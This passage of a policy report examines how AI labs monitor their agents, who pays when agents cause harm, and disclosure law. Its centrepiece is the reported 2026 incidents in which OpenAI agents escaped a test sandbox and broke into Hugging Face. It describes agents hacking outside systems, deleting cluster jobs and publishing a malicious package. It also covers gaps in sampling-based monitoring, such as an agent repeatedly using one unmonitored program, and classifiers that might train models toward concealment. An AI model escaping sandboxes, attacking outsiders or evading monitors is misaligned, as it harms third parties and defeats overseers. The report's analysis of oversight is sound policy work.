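After these monitors, another automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers to read. At that pace, they would need about 20 weeks to read the 1,009 alerts in the invented example. About 30,000 agents run at once, so the researchers read a tiny share of what the agents do and depend on the automated stages to select the right trajectories.

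The monitoring also does not cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to turn it off. Anthropic describes these weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

These rates describe the system in mid-July. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use with its frontier models.

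### What a small sample can find

To see where the 2% in the table comes from, suppose again that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and that the lab reviews a random 0.2% of sessions. Each harmful session has a 99.8% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all 10 escape is 0.998 to the 10th power, or about 98%. That leaves the lab with only about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Even a perfect monitor can't improve on that, because it never receives the unreviewed sessions. There would have to be about 350 harmful sessions for the lab to have an even chance of seeing at least one.

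According to the security blog, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened on the kind of traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%.

Anthropic is in a better position than the example in one respect, because its published rates apply to outputs, tool calls and other traffic, and one session can contain hundreds of these. If each of the 10 harmful sessions made 200 requests, and Anthropic sampled 0.2% of requests independently, it would have about a 98% chance of reviewing at least one of their requests. However, most requests in a harmful session look ordinary, so a reviewer who saw only the command that joins two strings would learn very little.

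It therefore helps that one of Anthropic's monitors reads prompts too. An agent's prompt usually contains the earlier steps of its task, so sampling one late request can expose much of the trajectory. Roughly half of the tokens from agent programs reach this monitor at some point. That is far more than 0.2%, but it applies only to the common agent programs, not to less common ways of running a model.

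Anthropic's risk assessment depends on agents needing more than one attempt to cause harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises how this argument applies to internal harms that Anthropic could still reverse. A model would probably make several harmful attempts, and many of them would occur in monitored traffic. Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then limit the damage.

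When tool calls are sampled at 25%, the chance of reviewing at least one of three attempts is 58%, so the argument is reasonable there. When traffic is sampled at 0.2%, the chance is only about 0.6%. The argument also assumes that the attempts are spread across different programs. An agent that always works through the same unmonitored program can make any number of attempts without one being sampled, as the subagents on the cluster could have done.

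thezvi doubts that detection would be enough even then. Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour from its models, so the dangerous kind would have to look different for anyone to react to it. This seems right to me as a worry about early warning signs: if reviewers often see agents working around obstacles to finish their tasks, they may file one more case under the same heading.

### Blocking an action before it runs

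Before July, OpenAI and Anthropic monitored their agents' everyday work more closely than their tests. OpenAI had prioritised monitoring internal deployments and frontier training. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The break-ins at outside organisations happened during evaluations.

Anthropic took months to find its own incidents, and has since built a classifier that runs during its internal evaluations. The classifier flags a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

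Training needs a different version of the classifier. If a model earns less reward whenever the classifier catches it, training may reinforce any behavior that avoids detection, including better concealment. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid this incentive, then used it in the riskier training environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

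Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run a similar monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The model is supposed to break into the target machine, but using the same technique on a neighbouring machine is an incident. Without the scope, the monitor can't distinguish the two, so it will either interrupt every test or miss attacks on machines outside the scope.

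Anthropic runs its staff's most autonomous agents in sandboxes or with auto mode's classifiers. An automated reviewer also checks changes to infrastructure code before they merge. Anthropic had already listed AI-assisted code review among its blocking measures in April.

Code review can catch harm that session monitoring misses. If an agent hides a backdoor in a program, the change still has to pass review, even if nobody recorded the session that produced it. But code review helps only with harm done through code changes. The agent that deleted jobs on the cluster did so by issuing a command, so there was no code change to review.

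### What labs watch in public use

Anthropic's February Risk Report treats harmful users and harmful agents as separate problems. The defences it lists against people seeking chemical or biological weapons are real-time classifiers, manual vetting of users exempt from those classifiers, and searches for widely available ways around the safeguards. The defences it lists against sabotage by Anthropic's own models are internal monitoring, security controls and tests for dangerous goals. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview also separated the two problems by excluding intentional misuse from the threat it examined.

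The same record of an agent's actions can lead to different questions in each setting. If a customer's agent collects passwords from a company's computers, the lab wants to know whether the customer has permission to test those computers. If an employee's agent does this inside the lab, the lab already knows who the employee is and wants to know whether they asked the agent to do it.

In serious cases, Anthropic's investigators also track particular groups of attackers over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm each group caused. It concludes that AI helps attackers throughout an operation, and that this is a more pronounced risk than mass-producing exploits. A monitor that looked only for exploit code would miss much of that activity.

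When Anthropic finds a violation, it can warn the user or suspend or close the account. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse may not have grown as much as this nearly eightfold rise, because growth in users, better detection or a wave of automatically created accounts could all raise the total. The total is also a poor measure of dangerous use because Anthropic takes action over breaches of its commercial terms and its rules on supported countries too.

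Banning an account does little when the agent itself causes the harm. A ban at least forces a criminal to get another account, but if an agent wrecks an honest customer's project, the same model will still be running in other customers' sessions. The lab has to change the model, its safeguards or its access. Anthropic does look for some of these cases. For example, it has compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. Usually, though, the customer is best placed to notice the harm.

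### Retention limits and private contracts

Customers also limit what a lab can monitor, because their sessions contain code, documents and secrets that belong to them. Some have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the lab does not keep their prompts and outputs. A real-time classifier can still check each request, but the lab has no history to search later.

Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. An attacker might ask for a network scan on Monday and a login script on Thursday, and either request alone could come from an ordinary administrator. According to the security blog, Anthropic also wants to protect customers whose accounts or keys have been stolen. It has seen attackers use stolen access to attack the customer's own systems, and caught several only by looking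 across many requests.

The forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, by lebovic, quotes retention terms that cover all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' services. Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety, not to train new Claude models on it, and to log human access to it. One commenter objected that Anthropic promises deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that with a coding agent, "all traffic" can amount to a company's entire codebase. The objection has some force, since an agent may send the lab far more of a customer's material than the customer would paste into a chat.

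Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking and healthcare. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's safeguards still check for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so Anthropic is less able to spot a slow attack through their accounts. How well the system works against a dishonest administrator at the customer will depend on who can alter or delete the records.

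Even 30 days is short compared with how long labs have taken to discover their own failures. Anthropic took more than six months to notice the January break-in. If the same thing had happened in a customer's session, Anthropic would normally have deleted the record long before anyone looked for it.

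## Who bears the loss when an agent does harm?

When a lab deletes a session record, it may also delete the evidence an injured person needs to claim compensation. Even if the record survives, the party that caused the risk is often not the first to lose money, and yet another party may end up paying.

Suppose again that the ticket company's agent wipes the company's live bookings database. The lab trained a model that can make such a mistake, and the company gave the agent access to the database, so both helped cause the risk. The travellers lose first, because their bookings are gone. The company then refunds them, and its contract with the lab largely determines how much of that money it can recover.

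| What happens | Who causes the risk | Who loses first | Who probably pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public agent deletes its user's files | Lab and user | User | User, apart from a small claim on the lab |
| A public agent wipes a business customer's database | Lab and business | The business and its own customers | The business, apart from a capped claim on the lab |
| A public agent attacks a stranger's system | Lab and whoever ran the agent | Stranger | Lab or whoever ran the agent, if the stranger can prove a claim; otherwise the stranger |
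| An internal agent damages the lab's systems | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| An internal agent attacks a stranger's system | Lab | Stranger | Lab, if it settles or the stranger can prove a claim; otherwise the stranger |

### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task, including by setting limits and reviewing its actions. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so many users will probably fail to meet this duty without realising it.

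OpenAI gives business customers an *indemnity* (a promise to cover their costs) against claims that the output they use infringes someone's intellectual property. This helps a customer whose agent copies protected code, but not one whose agent deletes a database. Customers can lose this protection if they switch off or ignore a relevant safety feature, and it doesn't apply to features in preview or beta.

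A liability cap can limit how much a customer recovers for its own losses. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract that its Services Agreement appears to have replaced, neither side's total liability could exceed what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the ticket company had paid $200,000 in fees over that period and lost $30 million, it could have recovered at most $200,000. The contract also excluded lost profits in most cases. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the ticket company's lawyers would have tried to prove one of those.

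Customers also indemnified OpenAI against outsiders' claims about a customer's applications, its inputs, or use that broke OpenAI's rules, and the cap did not limit this indemnity. If travellers had sued OpenAI over an agent in the ticket company's booking app, OpenAI could have recovered the whole cost from the company. The company's own claim against OpenAI would have been capped at $200,000.

Individuals have a different contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, reports that the terms cap what a consumer can recover at twelve months' payments or $100. Even if the larger amount applies, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Residents of Europe have separate terms.

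Anthropic's contracts had a similar structure in 2025. The commercial terms capped liability at twelve months' fees and indemnified paying customers only against intellectual-property claims. The consumer terms capped liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever was greater.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving most of the loss with customers. They choose which folders, passwords and permissions to give the agent, and a lab that charges $20 a month can't insure every database its customers might connect. The argument is weaker when the lab made the mistake, as with the startup flaws in Claude Code, which customers could not easily have prevented.

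None of these contracts binds outsiders. If the ticket company's agent breaks into another firm's server, that firm can sue the ticket company, the lab or both, and the cap doesn't limit its claim. Outsiders have already sued over public products, though not over agents. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

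### When the lab is developer, operator and user

When a lab uses an agent internally, it trains the model, sets its permissions and gives it the task, so there is no customer to share the blame. If the agent damages only the lab's own systems, as when a subagent deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, the lab loses computation and its employees' time.

An injured stranger has no contract with the lab that covers this use, so the liability cap and arbitration clause don't apply, but the stranger also has no promise to enforce. The claim has to rest on a statute or on *tort law*, the general law on compensating people for wrongful harm. The stranger has to prove what happened, and the lab holds most of the evidence.

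A stranger harmed by a lab's agent would most naturally sue for negligence. The stranger must show that the lab owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the chance and size of the harm it would prevent. Checking for an open internet connection before a hacking test takes almost no effort, so a lab that skips the check would have trouble defending itself.

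OpenAI has a better defence for the July breach of Hugging Face, because its agents escaped through a vulnerability that the company didn't know about. But the test measured whether models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that capable models would look for such a flaw and might find one.

Proving a loss that courts will recognize may be harder. US courts often refuse to compensate strangers for financial harm caused by carelessness when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. A break-in that takes up two weeks of a company's engineers' time could fall under this rule, although a court might treat corrupted data or disabled servers as damaged property.

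A victim with weak security may also bear part of the loss. Hugging Face's investigators found two flaws in the software that processes its datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. One exposed passwords and keys, and the other let an intruder run code on a live server. California juries can reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so if Hugging Face had lost $5 million and a jury held it 20% responsible, it would receive $4 million.

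### Who has to know about a computer break-in?

Anti-hacking laws avoid some of these problems. Under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, a victim can recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, which is a large part of the cost of a break-in. But the act requires *knowing* access without permission, and the main federal law requires *intentional* access. Legislators wrote both laws for human hackers. An employee who starts an evaluation usually doesn't know that an agent will attack Hugging Face, and the agent is not a legal person.

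Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in September. It alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and also that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

If a court accepted the first answer, labs' transcripts would become very important evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised in each of its four runs that the company it was attacking was real. But courts have no settled rule on whether a model's written reasoning counts as its developer's knowledge, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that such reasoning does not reliably show what a model believed.

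In federal law, wilful blindness generally means that a person believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Even serious carelessness isn't enough. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Under an anti-hacking law, the difference between "ignored" and "missed" could decide the case, because staff who missed the signs were at most negligent, while staff who understood them and chose not to look further might have been wilfully blind.

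California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to both a lab running internal agents and a company using a public one. But the law creates no new right to compensation, and the victim must still prove the claim. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else shares the fault.

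### Strict liability and defective products

*Strict liability* makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain very risky even when everyone is careful. Testing a model's ability to attack computers is somewhat similar, since outsiders can do little to protect themselves. But the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, and several of the 2026 incidents involved failures that ordinary care would have prevented, which a court would probably treat as negligence.

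*Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. In the United States it normally applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it might cover a public agent, although courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. It is unlikely to cover a model that never leaves the lab, and the victim would have a stronger claim over how the lab used the model.

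The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of this by expressly including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so it doesn't apply to that summer's incidents. Under the directive, a consumer whose agent destroys the family photographs could claim against the lab even if the contract caps the lab's liability. The ticket company couldn't claim for its bookings, because only natural persons can claim compensation and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

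The directive could cover some software that a lab uses only internally. It defines "putting into service" as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, when nobody has placed it on the market before. An unreleased model that does daily work in a lab's Paris office could plausibly qualify, but one used only in San Francisco would not. It is unclear whether a test counts as use. In practice, the limits on who can claim matter more than this definition. Hugging Face is a company, so it would have no claim even if the agents had run in Paris.

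### What Hugging Face lost and what it asked for

Hugging Face had to expel the agents and work out what they had done. According to IBTimes UK, the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and July 13, and the agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's systems. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to security tests. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing material. The company has not disclosed what its response cost.

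In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million worth of computation and the agents' full records from OpenAI, which had agreed to neither, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted the computation to build better cyber defences, not as damages, so the figure doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost. The records would have let outsiders check OpenAI's account.

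The Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that Delangue told CNN he would not sue because Hugging Face had about 200 employees and neither the means nor the wish to fight long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. He also thought cooperation was more useful, and described the talks with OpenAI as good.

OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the negotiations failed, as Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports. The investment would not have been compensation, because the investor gets shares in return. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

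As of mid-November, there was no public record of compensation to Hugging Face or the other organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into. Private settlements are possible, but as far as is publicly known, the victims that investigated paid for it themselves, and some victims may not have noticed the break-ins.

### How public safeguards hindered the defence

Hugging Face bore a further burden when Claude refused to analyse the attack because of its safeguards. The company had to switch to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

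The refusals are understandable, because a defender who pastes in malicious code and asks how it works sends much the same request as a criminal who wants to improve it. Vetted access can separate the two, but a company must apply for it and get approval, ideally before an attack begins. A large bank probably has staff who would think of this, but a small company may first learn of the problem when a model refuses to help during an emergency.

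One case doesn't show that the safeguards do defenders more harm than good, because they also stop some attacks, and the companies spared never know it. Hugging Face also had a capable alternative and staff who could switch to it quickly. Still, its experience shows that stricter rules for the public don't protect outsiders from a lab's internal tests and can increase the losses those tests cause them.

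### Lawsuits and inquiries

Hugging Face chose not to sue, so others have had to test the law. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. It argues that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law and therefore also its Unfair Competition Law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation.

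LASST doesn't ask for damages, which a private party can't obtain under the Unfair Competition Law. To bring the case, LASST must itself have lost money or property. It argues that it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack, but OpenAI could reply that groups like LASST exist to respond to AI incidents. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit". As of October 1, the court had not set a date for a first hearing.

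Lawyers who spoke to CNBC described it as the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for an incident caused by systems acting on their own. One of them, Katie Nadro, said that no reported incident had led to a confirmed breach of outsiders' regulated data, according to Infobae. The lack of a confirmed breach would limit damages in many privacy claims. But California now alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If the state proves this, Nadro's point may no longer hold.

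California sued two OpenAI entities on November 16. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems. It also argues that the testing is a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

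The state relies heavily on a pattern of incidents. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An incident on September 20 may damage OpenAI's defense more than the total does. According to the state, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot, but the training run continued for another two hours. By then, OpenAI could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen such an escape.

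OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents support the claim about other labs. OpenAI's reply is a weak defence against a claim of carelessness, because an entire industry can be careless, but it could matter to a judge deciding what one company should have known. No court had ruled on any of California's claims when the state filed them.

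California asks for an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, the return of money obtained unfairly, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack.

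Little of this money would reach Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution returns what a defendant took from people, such as fees from misled customers. Hugging Face spent money on its investigation, but none of it went to OpenAI. An injunction could still protect future victims.

Official inquiries have mostly sought information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces one such effort by several states. It describes the July model as "released" by OpenAI, but the model was running in an internal evaluation, which is legally different. California subpoenaed OpenAI in October and complains that it received little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In early August, no criminal investigation of the company was publicly known.

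### An invented example of a lab's incentives

Suppose a lab can gain $10 million by using an unreleased model in its research, but there is a 1% chance that the model's agents will cause outsiders a $2 billion loss. The lab expects to pay a quarter of any such loss. That estimate would be about right if half of the loss fell on victims who never discovered the cause or couldn't afford to sue, and courts made the lab pay for half of the rest.

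| Invented figures | For the lab | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if the accident happens | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $5 million | $20 million |
| Expected result | $5 million gain | $10 million loss |

The lab goes ahead even though the overall result is a net loss. It would stop only if it expected to pay more than half of the loss.

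The same gap discourages precautions. Suppose better isolation costs $4 million and halves the chance of the accident. It would be worth buying for society, whose expected loss would fall by $10 million. But the lab's expected cost would fall by only $2.5 million, so a lab that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

The example assumes that only the lab benefits. If the research also gave patients better medicines worth more than $10 million beyond what they paid, using the agents would be worth the risk to society. But the patients who gained would not be the people whose systems the agents attacked, so the question of compensation would remain.

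Customers of public products face a similar problem, because their contracts leave them with most of the loss. But they can refuse the product, limit the agent's permissions or buy from a competitor, whereas Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Do reputation, insurance and damage to its own systems restrain a lab?

A lab also has its own reasons to be careful. In the example, it would break even if the accident cost it a further $500 million in lost customers and investors, since 1% of that is the missing $5 million. A large lab could plausibly lose that much. OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model over safety concerns shortly before LASST sued, although no court had ordered it to.

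The risk to a lab's reputation deters it only if the public learns of its accidents, and according to California's figures OpenAI had published about a third of its losses of control. If the accident in the example had only a one-in-three chance of becoming public, the damage to the lab's reputation would have to be $1.5 billion, rather than $500 million, to have the same deterrent effect. This probably overstates the problem, because a $2 billion accident would be much harder to hide than a brief escape from a sandbox. But small incidents are warning signs of larger ones, and a lab that can hide them has less reason to fix their causes.

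The lab's own systems are also at risk. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of critical systems inside the company, which had to shut down its training containers for a time in July. Suppose $500 million of the $2 billion loss falls on the lab. It bears all of that plus a quarter of the remaining $1.5 billion, or $875 million. Its expected cost rises from $5 million to $8.75 million, still less than the $10 million gain.

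This motive is strongest when the same precaution protects both the lab and outsiders, as a better sandbox does. It does little to prevent accidents that harm outsiders but not the lab. For example, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on other companies' machines.

Insurance is a weaker restraint than it may seem. An insurer pays the claims the lab would otherwise pay, which in the example are a quarter of the loss. If the premium matches the risk, the lab pays about $5 million a year instead of facing a 1% chance of paying $500 million, and going ahead still looks profitable. If the premium doesn't depend on how the lab behaves, insurance reduces what the lab pays for being careless. Insurance helps most when the insurer inspects the lab's controls and charges less for good ones, or refuses to cover a lab with bad ones.

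An insurer would need to know how often agents escape and how much damage they do, and labs disclose few of these figures. Insurers have been cautious about AI generally, and in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. California law also bars insurers from covering wilful acts. If a victim proved that a lab had knowingly caused a break-in, the lab might have to pay from its own funds. That would deter labs more strongly, but the victim could go unpaid if the lab ran out of money.

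Together, these pressures can make the $10 million use unprofitable. If a lab expects to bear $875 million of the loss, another $125 million of damage to its reputation is enough. But the lab's expected cost would then be $10 million, while society's would still be $20 million. The lab would therefore go ahead with a use that earned $15 million, leaving society as a whole $5 million worse off.

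## What does the law require labs to disclose about internal use?

Victims and insurers can respond only to accidents they learn about. A disclosure law can make a lab report an accident it would rather keep quiet and can help officials learn of a danger before anyone gets hurt.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how they can comply.

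| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on a model | At release only | At release only | When the company places the model on the market |
| Safety framework | Published; must cover internal use | Published; must cover internal use | General description of the company's processes, covering the model's whole life |
| Review of risks before use | Before release or "extensive" internal use | Before release or "extensive" internal use | Throughout the life of a model within the Act's scope |
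| Summaries of risk from internal use | To the state, normally every three months; confidential | To the state, normally every three months; confidential | No equivalent |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, including incidents in internal use | Within 72 hours, including incidents in internal use | Serious incidents throughout the model's life |

*Compiled from the text of SB 53, summaries of the amended RAISE Act, and Kwon and Casper's analysis.*

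In all three places, companies don't have to make their fullest disclosures until release. The rules that cover internal use mostly require general descriptions of a company's methods, which California and New York require it to publish, and short summaries of risk, which stay confidential.

### California's rules

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Vetted access therefore counts as deployment, but giving a model to a testing company such as Irregular does not.

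Before deploying a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of *catastrophic risk* and outsiders' role in them. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Anthropic did not need to publish such a report for Model 2, because it used the model only internally.

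Other duties do cover internal use. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

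Because of the word "any", a lab that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty of this kind can reward companies for assessing less, unless the law sets a minimum. In California, a company must carry out the assessments it promises in its framework, which partly supplies that minimum, but the company writes the framework itself.

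The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need to know may read them. The state can pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that permits this does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because the federal government is usually better placed than a state agency to judge a threat to national security.

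Legislators intended this secrecy. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general can seek that amount for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

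### What counts as using a model "extensively"?

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the amount of computation or how much the company relies on the results.

Suppose 20 researchers try a new model for a week, then 500 engineers use it to write code, and by the third month it runs thousands of agents day and night. Use in the third month is surely extensive, but the review is supposed to come before the decision to use the model extensively. If use grows a little every day, there may never be a day when anyone makes that decision. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 "heavily" by August, so the company could hardly deny extensive use by then, but it's much harder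 to say when that use began.

The missing definition matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest when they call it a critical ambiguity, because the word appears only in the requirement about reviews before use. A lab that called its use "limited" might avoid that review, but it would still have to manage risk from internal use and send summaries.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment repealed the 2025 version and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, so older descriptions of the act can mislead. Like SB 53, the act requires the framework to cover internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and it does not define "extensively".

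New York is stricter in some respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a company needs the department's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for summaries, according to Davis Polk. Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew every two years. The state can write further rules, which might clarify some of the vague terms.

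California gives whistleblowers more help than New York does. Under SB 53, large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper. The Act also gives injured outsiders no right to sue, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes, so a victim like Hugging Face would still have to rely on general liability law.

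### Does the EU AI Act reach a lab's own agents?

The EU rules take more interpretation. The AI Act applies to an AI system once somebody puts it into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use". A lab that runs a coding agent for its staff in Paris seems to meet that definition.

However, the duties to assess and reduce the most serious risks fall on providers of general-purpose *models*, and Article 2 mentions these models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper connect these duties to internal use through Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An agent is a model connected to tools, so most internal agents should count as such systems.

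Recital 97 is the weakest part of this argument, because recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create duties. It also makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but says that models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports covering a lab's best models even when they are used only internally, although the question remains untested.

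A lab might instead claim a research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Following an analysis by Pistillo, Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model built to study deception, but not one that helps engineers develop the next commercial product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product is placed on the market or put into service. That would be a stronger defense for an early test of an unreleased model than for months of everyday use by staff.

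Even if the law covers internal agents, officials may learn little about them. The Code requires a company to submit a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results and a description of what the model can do, when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, officials mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's processes in general terms. If Recital 97 makes internal use equivalent to placing a model on the market, one could argue that the Model Report is due for internal models too, though Kwon and Casper don't make that argument.

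### Would the 2026 incidents have required a report?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt in the 2026 break-ins, and no known loss came near $1 billion.

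The remaining kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on August 10 that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They thought the incident arguably met the requirements on deception and evaluations, the latter because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not whether its models would deceive the company. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest requirement to show, since the incident injured nobody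 and cost little compared with a catastrophe.

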